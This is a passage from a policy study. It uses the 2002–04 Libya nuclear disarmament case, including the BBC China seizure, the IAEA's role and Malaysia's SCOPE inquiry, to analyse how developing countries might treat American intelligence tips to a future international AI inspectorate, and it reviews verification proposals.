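The two governments had identified Libya as another customer by about early 2002, according to *They Will Laugh at Us* (Pauly, 2025), a study of how they persuaded Libya to disarm. In February 2002, American intelligence recorded Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's secret programme. The Arms Control Association reported that when Libya confessed in December 2003, the IAEA acknowledged that it had not known about the country's enrichment work. The two governments, both IAEA member states, had apparently kept a serious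 violation from the inspectors for almost two years.

The United States and Britain also hid the intelligence from Israel, although developing states often suspect the three countries of working together. Pauly explains that Washington feared Israel might wreck the talks with Libya or bomb the country, and that a committee of Israel's parliament later complained about the secrecy.

### The BBC China and Libya's confession

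The talks began in March 2003, when Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that they wanted to clear the air about Libya's weapons. The two sides made little progress for six months. Gaddafi met the American and British negotiators in September and angrily denied having such weapons.

The CIA then learned that centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship. In early October, with German and Italian consent, officials diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers of parts listed in the ship's papers as "used machine parts". John Bolton, a senior American arms control official who did not know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. Tenet stopped him, and on 7 October the negotiators told Libya about the seizure in private.

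Libya let American and British experts visit later that month but still hid much of its nuclear work. On 20 November the CIA's negotiator gave Kusa a disc with the recording of Khan. During a second visit, in December, the Libyans admitted to a weapons programme and handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

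Pauly argues that Gaddafi expected the United States to use a confession as grounds for an attack, so he admitted only what his accusers already knew. Each time they showed him more evidence, he had less to lose by admitting it. According to Saif al-Islam, his father was also reassured because they had not publicised the seizure.

Showing the evidence put a CIA informant at risk. The agency expected the seizure to alert Khan to a traitor, and it warned the informant, a Swiss engineer in the network named Urs Tinner. The governments that refused to let Iran have copies of their files in 2008 did not take that risk, but the Libyan talks show that an intelligence service will risk a source when it expects enough in return.

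Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision. The invasion frightened Gaddafi, but Pauly finds that fear alone did not persuade him. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December, Gaddafi hesitated over a nearly finished deal, and Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, had to reassure him by telephone.

### The quarrel over who would lead

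The CIA and MI6 had not told the IAEA about their experts' visits. Once the deal was public, the Bush administration wanted American and British experts to take the lead in identifying and destroying the nuclear programme, because their governments had obtained the confession. The IAEA replied that verification was its job under the treaty. *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (Mail & Guardian, 2004) quotes a source as saying that if other countries did their own verification, "they will be tampering with the forensics".

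The IAEA said Libya was nowhere near producing a nuclear bomb, while Washington and London thought the programme was further along than the Agency realised, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Agreement reached on dismantling nuke program*. On 19 January 2004 ElBaradei met Bolton and a British official in Vienna, where they agreed that the Agency would verify the programme and the United States and Britain would move sensitive items out of the country, the IAEA announced.

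The United States flew Libya's centrifuge parts home that month, so inspectors had to examine much of the evidence in the country that had made the accusation. The warhead documents, however, were stored under the Agency's own seal, and its experts tested the paper and the printing dates, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004).

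The Agency's later findings mostly support its earlier view of how far Libya had got. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but none of their rotating parts ever arrived, and it had not finished assembling a working group of the older model. Inspectors found no sign that anyone had used the designs to work on a weapon. However, Washington was right about what Libya wanted. Libya confirmed that its aim since the mid-1980s had been to develop nuclear weapons. Even though the tip was accurate, inspectors were useful because they could judge separately how serious the violation was.

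### "For information purposes only"

On 10 March 2004, the Board found that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance". It asked ElBaradei to report them to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for correcting them. Annan (2004) forwarded the Board's resolution to the Council the next day in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*. The Council took note of the finding on 22 April in *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004).

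Goldschmidt uses Libya's case to show that a report to the Security Council need not lead to sanctions. The United States began lifting its own sanctions within months, and France later agreed to cooperate with Libya on civilian nuclear energy. In January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council.

As Goldschmidt points out, ElBaradei reported in almost the same words that Libya and Iran had each breached their obligation to comply with their safeguards agreements. The Board reached a finding on Libya less than three weeks after ElBaradei's report but took almost two years over Iran, mainly because Iran had promised European governments that it would suspend enrichment. The Board was not simply harsher on Iran, though a critic could call its treatment of the two countries inconsistent. Iran gained time by bargaining, and Libya faced almost no consequences after quickly accepting its finding.

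### Malaysia's inquiry

Malaysia was chairing NAM when the seizure led investigators to a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. On the evening of 10 November 2003, CIA and MI6 representatives visited the head of Special Branch, the Malaysian police's intelligence service. The police later published much of what they heard, in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation on* (2004).

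The visitors alleged that B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, worked closely with Khan and had used a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), to make centrifuge parts. They said the parts on the BBC China were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police could therefore investigate a specific man, firm, ship and date without needing to know who the CIA's informants were.

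The allegation was embarrassing because the prime minister's son, Kamaluddin Abdullah, was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent group, according to Dawn. The Pacific Forum reported that he acquired his stake after SCOPE completed the order, and that nothing indicated he knew about the order. The prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, learned of the tip on 13 November and ordered an investigation. But a SCOPE official said in early February that the police had first come to the factory only "two or three weeks ago", according to the Taipei Times (2004). By 8 February, initial inquiries had found no crime, according to Malaysiakini's *Initial probe clears Scope of wrongdoing over Libya nuke link* (2004).

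The full report, dated 20 February, is more substantial than that haste suggests. SCOPE's records showed that it had sent 14 types of component to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, for about 13 million ringgit. The quantities in the police's list of seized parts add up to more than 25,000. They included 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which is consistent with every centrifuge needing one of each.

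Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts said they could belong to many kinds of machine. The police concluded that nobody could identify the parts' purpose without knowing about the smuggling network. Inspectors in Iraq had faced the same difficulty with the aluminium tubes, but the surrounding evidence in that case pointed to rockets.

Tahir told the police about meetings between Khan and Libyan officials from 1997, and about an earlier sale of used centrifuges to Iran for about $3 million, delivered in cash in two briefcases. He also named middlemen from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain. The police reported that Tinner, the Swiss engineer, had supervised production at SCOPE. Tinner took back his drawings after each job and erased the copies on the computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk with him.

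The police accepted that SCOPE's managers had believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. That conclusion is plausible, given how carefully Tinner covered his tracks, but it relies largely on what the staff and Tahir said, and the police were investigating a firm connected to the prime minister's family. If Tinner was already working for the CIA while he ran the machines, American intelligence had a source inside the factory that Malaysia was about to be blamed for.

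The police thought SCOPE had broken no law, and said the additional protocol, which Malaysia had not signed, would not have covered the seized parts. They were probably wrong about the protocol. Its list of exports that states must report includes purpose-built centrifuge housings and molecular pumps, and the ship was carrying thousands of both.

### Malaysia's complaint about being singled out

Bush described the Malaysian connection in a speech on 11 February 2004. Malaysia summoned an American diplomat and handed over a note saying that Bush had "unfairly and deliberately targeted" it, according to Business Recorder. The note pointed out that Bush had mentioned operatives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa but "failed to name the countries hosting them". The foreign minister, Syed Hamid Albar, said Malaysia was targeted merely for "being a Muslim country", according to The Star's *Malaysia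 to protest over Bush’s speech* (2004).

The complaint about the other suppliers was fair. In its final report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008), the IAEA traced the manufacture and shipping of equipment to 13 countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Japan and South Korea. The charge about religion is weaker, since the boxes on the ship gave Bush an obvious reason to mention Malaysia. Bolton also said there was "no whiff of an allegation" against the Malaysian government, according to Dawn's *N-trading* (2004).

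Instead of rejecting the intelligence, Malaysia's police gave the IAEA two preliminary reports, promised a complete one and asked the Agency to investigate the Europeans they had named. They opposed "a unilateral approach where investigations are monopolized by only certain countries". Naming these suspects was a more useful answer to selectivity than refusing to cooperate, because it gave inspectors new leads about people whom the informant had not mentioned in public. Malaysia was less willing to accept new duties itself. It said it would not sign the additional protocol, according to Malaysiakini's *M'sia won't sign nuclear protocol despite row*.

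### Why the findings held

The table compares Libya with the disputes over Iran's alleged warhead research and over Syria's reactor while Assad was in power.

| | Libya | Iran | Syria under Assad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | Yes, though incomplete | Admitted some activities but denied their purpose | None |
| Physical goods | Centrifuge parts, uranium and warhead designs | Uranium particles, but little equipment | Uranium particles from a cleared site |
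| Traces in other countries | Suppliers and records in 13 countries | Some, including a foreign expert | Little public evidence |
| Confirmation by other states | Several supplier states, including Pakistan | More than ten states gave information, which outsiders could not check | Little public evidence |
| Cost of admitting | Very low | Offers of trade, but also sanctions and a risk of attack | No deal like Libya's |

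Libya's confession mattered most, but inspectors could not simply believe it. Libya at first said its dealings with Khan's network began in 1995. In early 2007 members of the network told the Agency about earlier contacts, and Libya then acknowledged a meeting with Khan in 1984 and a purchase agreed around 1990. The Agency called many of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that it lacked the information to confirm them but had no credible information that contradicted them.

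Inspectors could check Libya's figures themselves against physical goods. Libya said it had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, and inspectors counted all 6,367 drums. They tested 160 drums chosen at random, then weighed and sampled another 23. The drums matched Libya's declaration and the producers' records. In the disputes over Iran's warhead research and Syria's reactor, inspectors had no comparable stock of equipment to examine.

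The records abroad are especially persuasive because they belonged to people with little reason to help the CIA. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a note for aluminium tubes that a German-owned firm in Singapore delivered to SCOPE. Each tube was the right size for two centrifuge casings. Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* cites Japanese press reports that SCOPE had also bought a Japanese measuring instrument that inspectors found in Libya. Even Iranian scientists supported Libya's account, stating that they had seen equipment in a Dubai store that Libya said it had ordered. To forge such a case, someone would have had to plant matching evidence in several countries and persuade suppliers to incriminate themselves.

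Other governments could also dispel suspicions that Libya could not disprove alone. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Libyan equipment, which could have meant Libya had secretly enriched uranium. Libya said the particles had come with imported parts. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the Agency centrifuge components to sample, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

Libya faced few consequences for admitting guilt. Unlike the other conditions, this made Libya more willing to talk but did not make the intelligence more accurate. It was also partly a result of the confession, since governments had little reason to punish a state that was giving up its weapons. The Board closed Syria's case only after a new government, with no reason to protect Assad, had opened the site, which suggests that willingness to talk can be decisive.

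### Pakistan, and Gaddafi's fall

The treatment of Pakistan was the clearest sign of selectivity. In September 2003 Tenet showed its president, Pervez Musharraf, nuclear blueprints that the CIA had stolen from Khan. "Thank you George, I will take care of this," Musharraf replied, according to Tobey. Because Pakistan was outside the NPT, the Board condemned Libya for its part in the trade while Pakistan ran its own inquiry, questioning Khan and refusing outsiders access to him.

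Libya received about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 2000 and 2001. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan had said some of it came by air from Pakistan. The Agency compared the impurities in the material with its records but found no match, and in 2008 it still could not say where the gas had come from, though Khan was an obvious person to ask.

American and British intelligence also missed some of Libya's weapons. After Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011, the new government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had hidden from the experts who dismantled his arsenal. Bolton had told Congress in 2003 that Libya was also pursuing biological weapons, but nobody found such a programme.

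The way Gaddafi fell changed how other governments saw his bargain. Britain had promised in writing in 2006 not to use force against Libya, but in 2011 it joined the United States and other NATO countries in bombing Gaddafi's forces during a civil war, and rebels killed him. The NATO governments acted because they feared a massacre, and the war does not cast doubt on the evidence of 2003. But it makes a similar confession harder to obtain, because a leader who admits to a weapons programme now has less reason to trust promises of safety. According to Pauly, President Obama's advisers hardly discussed the 2003 deal when they debated whether to intervene. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons to deter the United States.

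## How developing countries might receive American tips about AI

No inspectorate for artificial intelligence exists, so no government has had to decide whether to believe a tip sent to one. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, including independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year.

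Any forecast of how developing countries would treat American tips about AI must therefore be based on how they have behaved in other situations. The table ranks the evidence by how closely each situation resembles receiving such a tip.

| Evidence | How directly it bears on AI tips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to American claims about smuggled AI chips | Most directly | No inspectorate was involved, and the suspects were mostly companies |
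| Responses to nuclear tips | Fairly directly | The suspects and the technology were different |
| Votes on AI at the United Nations | Indirectly | Governments were not voting on inspections |
| Speeches and joint statements on AI | Indirectly | They cost little and rarely touch on verification |
| Opinion surveys | Hardly at all | They ask the public about AI, not about foreign intelligence |

### What governments have said about AI

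The Non-Aligned Movement's comments on AI have mostly concerned military uses. Its *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), which Uganda delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, asked for a "holistic, transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory framework" within the UN, in which all states would take part on an equal footing. It also said that no measure should undermine members' "inalienable right" to benefit from AI for peaceful purposes.

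That phrase comes from Article IV of the NPT, which Iran cites to defend its uranium enrichment. NAM's drafters have already begun applying nuclear language to AI, and a state that lost its chip supply because of an American tip could use the same argument.

But the statement also shows that NAM does not oppose inspections in new fields. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and NAM's members called this a continuing challenge. They asked for a binding protocol with verification measures, on the condition that the rules not discriminate between states. They also urged the one government that rejects negotiations to reconsider. They did not name it, but the United States abandoned talks on such a protocol in 2001.

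A week later the Non-Aligned Movement's foreign ministers adopted the *Kampala Declaration* (2025), which does not mention AI. It asks governments to stop drawing up "illegal and unilateral lists", such as lists of states that sponsor terrorism. American chip controls have also sorted countries into groups. At India's AI summit in February 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that President Trump had repealed a framework that put India in a "second tier", according to ThePrint. Developing countries would probably resist a tip that led to a new ranking of this kind, even if the tip was true.

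The leaders of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China, India, Russia and Iran, issued a separate statement on AI in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, respect for national sovereignty and fair access to the technology for every country. They warned that if a few actors controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, others could become dependent on them. The statement calls for independent audits to catch discrimination by AI systems, not breaches of an agreement. It does not cover military uses of AI.

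China helped to write that text, so it is poor evidence of what developing countries would say on their own. BRICS may also struggle to respond jointly to an American accusation. In May 2026 its foreign ministers were too divided over the Iran war to agree on a joint statement, according to *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (Backer, 2026).

Eighty-six countries and two international organisations initially backed the declaration from India's summit. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes its call for more affordable access to AI resources, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists respect for national sovereignty among its themes. The United States and China both endorsed it, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that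 it contained no concrete commitments. Since both countries could accept the text, support for it gives little indication of whom other governments would believe if the two accused each other.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Beforehand, organisers asked governments, companies and other groups for their priorities. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), only governments put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups chose safety.

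CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and lists the main themes, which do not include verification or intelligence. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, mentioned verification at a side event while arguing that global cooperation had worked before. She was not speaking for a government.

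Neither NAM's two texts nor the BRICS statement discusses inspecting AI or using intelligence to find violations. This silence does not imply consent, because nobody had proposed an AI inspectorate to these governments, and NAM also avoids the word "intelligence" in its nuclear papers after more than 30 years of argument about the subject.

### The vote on a scientific panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a panel that reviews research on AI. The United States forced a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel an overreach, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the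 vote and asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries, and Iran asked for impartial scientific guidance.

In disputes over nuclear inspections, developing states usually invoke sovereignty and Washington defends the international body. In the vote on the AI panel, these roles were reversed. The vote suggests that many developing countries want a common source of facts about AI that does not belong to one power. But the panel only summarises existing research and cannot inspect facilities, so supporting it commits a government to very little. In addition, 72 member states did not record a vote.

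Governments also began to argue about who should sit on the panel. Ukraine said the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Britain urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. An inspectorate that received secret tips would face the same questions with much more at stake.

In late 2025 the Assembly also adopted a new text on one narrow military risk, the use of AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. NAM had expressed grave concern about the same danger, but this does not imply agreement on who may report it.

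The United States opposes more than the panel. Kratsios told the Indian summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States would probably have the most tips to offer, but it is among the strongest opponents of a body that could receive them. If it later supported such a body but kept its own laboratories closed to inspectors, other states would have an obvious reason to distrust what it reported about theirs.

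### Claims about smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American officials say smugglers get around the controls through other countries. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, all members of NAM, are among the governments that have had to respond. None of the three responded as Iran did to the IAEA's questions.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about where computer servers would end up. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the investigation had followed an anonymous tip and that the servers, which may have contained chips from the American company Nvidia, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore asked the American and Malaysian governments for information, but said it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls.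 By using its own fraud law, Singapore could act on the suspicion without accepting the American rule behind it.

Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that Washington had asked the country to watch shipments of Nvidia chips closely. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. Malaysia created this duty itself, whereas after the Libyan affair of 2003–04 it had helped investigators but refused to accept new inspection duties.

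The Emirates made their promises before receiving the chips. G42, the country's main AI company, had already begun removing Chinese equipment to reassure American suppliers. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a huge data centre project in Abu Dhabi, and the American government said that the Emirates had agreed to align their security rules with American ones and prevent the chips from being diverted.

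These cases are the best available evidence that developing countries would act on American information about AI, but weaker evidence that they would believe it. Malaysia was negotiating over American tariffs in July 2025, and Washington was reportedly considering limits on chip sales to Malaysia. The Emirates wanted hundreds of thousands of chips. A government in that position has good reason to cooperate even if it thinks the accusation is exaggerated, much as India voted against Iran in 2005 while calling the finding unjustified.

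The three countries are also unusual in being fairly rich and heavily dependent on trade. The suspects were mostly private traders, whom a government could prosecute without admitting any guilt of its own. An American claim that a developing country's own army was secretly training a banned model would be a much harder test.

Some other governments have agreed in advance to cooperate more closely. By June 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. Chile and Panama, both NAM members, were among the newest. Tanner and colleagues report that Washington plans to work with Panama's ports and customs service to test a system for recording the origin of shipments. Such records could help check a tip about missing chips, but they could also give the United States more information from which to produce new tips, so a critic of return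 flow would want to know who keeps the data.

### Public opinion

Surveys add very little evidence about how developing countries would receive American tips. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos (2026), found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But people can be excited about a technology without trusting the country that makes it. An enthusiastic public might welcome action against a dangerous project, or it might resent a foreign accusation that threatened its access to AI. A useful survey would describe an American claim about a local data centre and ask whether people believed it, then repeat the question with China as the source.

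### When the informants are also the suspects

In the nuclear cases, the states that supplied the tips had little to fear from being inspected. AI is different because most of the important computers are in the countries with the best intelligence services. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

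If an inspectorate divided its visits in proportion to that computing power, 90 of every 100 would take place in the United States or China. An AI agreement that applied to both countries would therefore remove much of NAM's old complaint about unequal rules. Exempting them would leave out almost everything worth inspecting, and would make the complaint stronger than it has ever been over nuclear weapons.

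Rivalry should also make the tips less one-sided. The United States and China would each have good reason to report the other's violations, but neither would be eager to expose a data centre in a third country that served its own companies. If two similar centres in Southeast Asia broke the same limit, one working for a Chinese firm and the other for an American firm, the United States would probably report only the first. The host government could fairly call that selective, even though the tip was correct.

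Developing countries would mostly enter these disputes as hosts, buyers or transit points for chips. This makes a tip easier for their governments to accept than a nuclear accusation, since they can blame a tenant or a shipping agent.

American tips are harder to accept because American companies sell chips and AI services, so an accusation against a Chinese competitor could win them customers. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* quotes Pakistan's defence minister telling the Security Council in 2025 that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly". A year later Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) includes that speech with statements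 from ten other countries.

If the United States accused a country of misusing AI chips, it could also stop approving sales without anyone else's permission. By contrast, it needs votes on the IAEA's Board to get a formal finding that a country has hidden nuclear work. Because the accused country might cooperate just to keep buying chips, quick cooperation would be a poor sign that the evidence had persuaded it.

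### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this.

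Few governments outside the talks seem to have commented on them directly. None of the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote from September's speeches mentions the talks, though some speakers may not yet have known of them. These governments' views have to be inferred from what they said about rule-making in general. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules, and Türkiye called for a UN convention. Guterres later described the concentration of military AI in two countries and a few companies as "an extremely dangerous development".

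Governments of developing countries would probably welcome talks that made an accident or a war less likely. They would be less willing to accept an inspectorate whose rules the two powers had settled between themselves. A treaty written by two states would start with a worse reputation than the NPT, which privileges five states.

An accusation that Washington and Beijing made together would usually deserve more weight than one from either alone, since they have separate sources and seldom want to help each other. But their agreement would be weaker evidence if they accused a third country that was trying to build a leading model of its own, because both would gain from stopping it. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models, and his government would quickly suspect this motive if the first joint tip concerned an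 Indian laboratory.

Some governments would object to the inspectorate itself, whoever supplied its information. Nigeria's vice president said his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance, although his country has joined Pax Silica.

### Likely responses

Distrust of American tips has several sources. False American claims about Iraq are still well known, the attacks on Iran came while it was under inspection, and NAM has since called those attacks a grave threat to the integrity of the whole safeguards system. A government might also worry that revealing the location and contents of its largest data centre would give an enemy a target. Many governments also have little experience to draw on. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in any discussion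 on AI. That is about two-thirds of the delegations CADE counted.

There is also evidence that developing countries might accept American tips. Most NAM members on the IAEA's Board voted for several resolutions based partly on Western intelligence, and Malaysia and Singapore investigated the claims about chips. Small states may even ask for more information than Washington wants to give. At the Barbados summit, Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and said buyers must be able to shut a system off. Guterres asked for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses. A country that fears harm from an American or Chinese system needs to hear about that system's failures, and the companies and governments involved may be the only ones who know about them.

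Responses will probably vary with what the tip alleges and what the government stands to lose. A private tip about a company or a warehouse, sent to a country that depends on American chips, would probably lead to an investigation. The chip cases support this forecast better than any other. If Washington announced the tip before the government had looked into it, that same government might complain of being singled out but still investigate, as Malaysia did in 2004.

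A tip that accused a developing country's own government would meet much more resistance. That government would deny it and demand the evidence, and most of its neighbours would wait to see what inspectors found. States under American sanctions, or close to Russia or China, would reject it at once. That group has been small on the IAEA's Board, but it could grow if China lobbied harder over AI than it has over Iran. China is already building its own institutions, and twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization.

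If an American tip implicated China, many developing countries would try not to take a side. Many abstained in votes on Iran after 2022, and most have more to lose from a quarrel with Beijing than from one with Tehran. They would probably respond the same way to a Chinese tip about an American laboratory.

Dependence on one supplier should affect these choices, but American and Chinese influence work differently. A data centre needs new chips every few years, which gives Washington lasting influence over its owner. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and a country that already has a copy can keep running it even if Beijing objects. China's influence depends more on cloud services, loans and trade. A country that runs Chinese models on American chips therefore has a stronger immediate reason to cooperate with Washington than with Beijing, at least until China can supply enough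 good chips itself.

The United States could make its tips more credible by reporting a violation by an American company early on. Other governments would take that report seriously because it would hurt American interests. Corroboration from Britain or Israel would not have the same effect, because many of the governments that doubt American intelligence also doubt British and Israeli intelligence.

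Capacity-building, the developing countries' own first demand, would also help, though it can look like a way of changing the subject from safety to aid. A government with its own engineers and computers can test part of a claim about a data centre on its territory instead of just deciding whom to believe. Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of advanced chips that countries could share. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that every region should be able to examine the AI systems it uses. If those plans succeed, more governments could check American tips for themselves.

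## Handling tips at an AI inspectorate

Researchers have drafted detailed plans for checking an AI agreement. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Researchers have written a lot about finding hidden computers, but much less about what should happen when one government accuses another.

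### What the proposals say about intelligence

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. A technical body would carry out the checks, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make the decisions.

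Under the draft, the technical body would get its intelligence mainly from governments, because Scher and colleagues think giving it its own spy service would be unprecedented. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. It could reject individual inspectors and would face at most 20 short-notice challenge inspections a year, but the draft does not entitle it to see the evidence.

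A challenge inspection requires "credible information" and the agreement of every Council member. As long as the Council has only two members, either can block a visit to its own laboratories or those of a friendly state, a power no non-aligned state has.

On sending information back to governments, the draft does the opposite of what Blix wanted for UNSCOM's successor. Inspectors may tell the Council only what bears on the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Those two governments make up the Council, so the first rule protects very little. Scher and colleagues are probably right that both powers will insist on drawing their own conclusions.

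A non-aligned government would probably worry most about the article on "Protective Actions", which lets a party sabotage or bomb AI hardware on "credible evidence" that a state or company is building superintelligence or is about to. Force is meant to be a last resort, the attacker must explain itself in public, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards, but nobody has to inspect the site first. Scher and colleagues list among their precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 attacks on Iran, the two cases behind the charge that inspections help attackers.

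*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features in chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence. It acknowledges that third parties would find intelligence hard to verify. It suggests that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, because each would want to catch the other cheating. That is a reasonable answer to bias between the two powers, but it does not help a third country that is accused. The paper says that designing the institution is not its focus.

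Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treat satellites and spying as a check on whether states have declared everything. Their main concern for the inspected state is keeping its secrets safe, and they take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, recommends three streams of information for AI: open sources, voluntary disclosures and independent measurements, with no separate stream for tips from other governments.

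Other proposals have a similar gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that contain detailed technical measures. Six include challenge inspections, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten leave other researchers to work out who should run the system, what should trigger a response and how states should settle disputes.

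### A procedure in nine steps

The nuclear and Iraqi cases suggest how to fill the gap. Steps marked "inference" in the table do not come from any of these proposals, and the argument for them is based on how earlier inspectorates handled tips.

| Step | Charge it answers | Sign of failure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal coverage | Unequal rules | Informants' own laboratories get fewer visits than their computing power would imply | Partly Scher and colleagues |
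| 2. Register of tips | Selective disclosure | Important tips arrive by telephone and nobody logs them | Inference |
| 3. Independence check | Credulous staff | Reports cite "several states" without counting separate origins | Inference |
| 4. Threshold for inquiry | Selective pursuit | Similar evidence leads to a visit in one country but not in another | Partly Scher and colleagues |
| 5. Notice and disclosure | Hidden evidence | The accused first learns of a claim from the final report | Notice from Scher and colleagues; disclosure is an inference |
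| 6. Inspection | Findings that rest on tips alone | Inspectors ask about matters unrelated to AI | Scher and colleagues, with a different team |
| 7. Reasoned finding | Political voting | One overall verdict covers strong and weak claims alike | Inference |
| 8. Ban on return flow | Leaks to hostile militaries | An informant knows details that the Council never received | Inference |
| 9. Audit of tips not pursued | Selective pursuit | The auditor cannot get the files | Inference |

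### Coverage and the sorting of tips

Equal coverage means that inspectors apply the same rules to every declared site above a certain size, including the laboratories of the governments that send most of the tips. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this, but they would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, which they admit could look unfair. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments may refuse inspections at such sites altogether.

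The alternative is to exempt the two powers, as the NPT exempts five states. That would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave most of the important computers unchecked. A compromise would let each state keep a limited amount of computing power under lighter checks. The limit should be a fixed amount rather than a percentage of each state's total, because even 5 per cent of America's computing power is more than most countries own. Equal coverage would hurt the leading companies most, since they have the most valuable secrets to expose.

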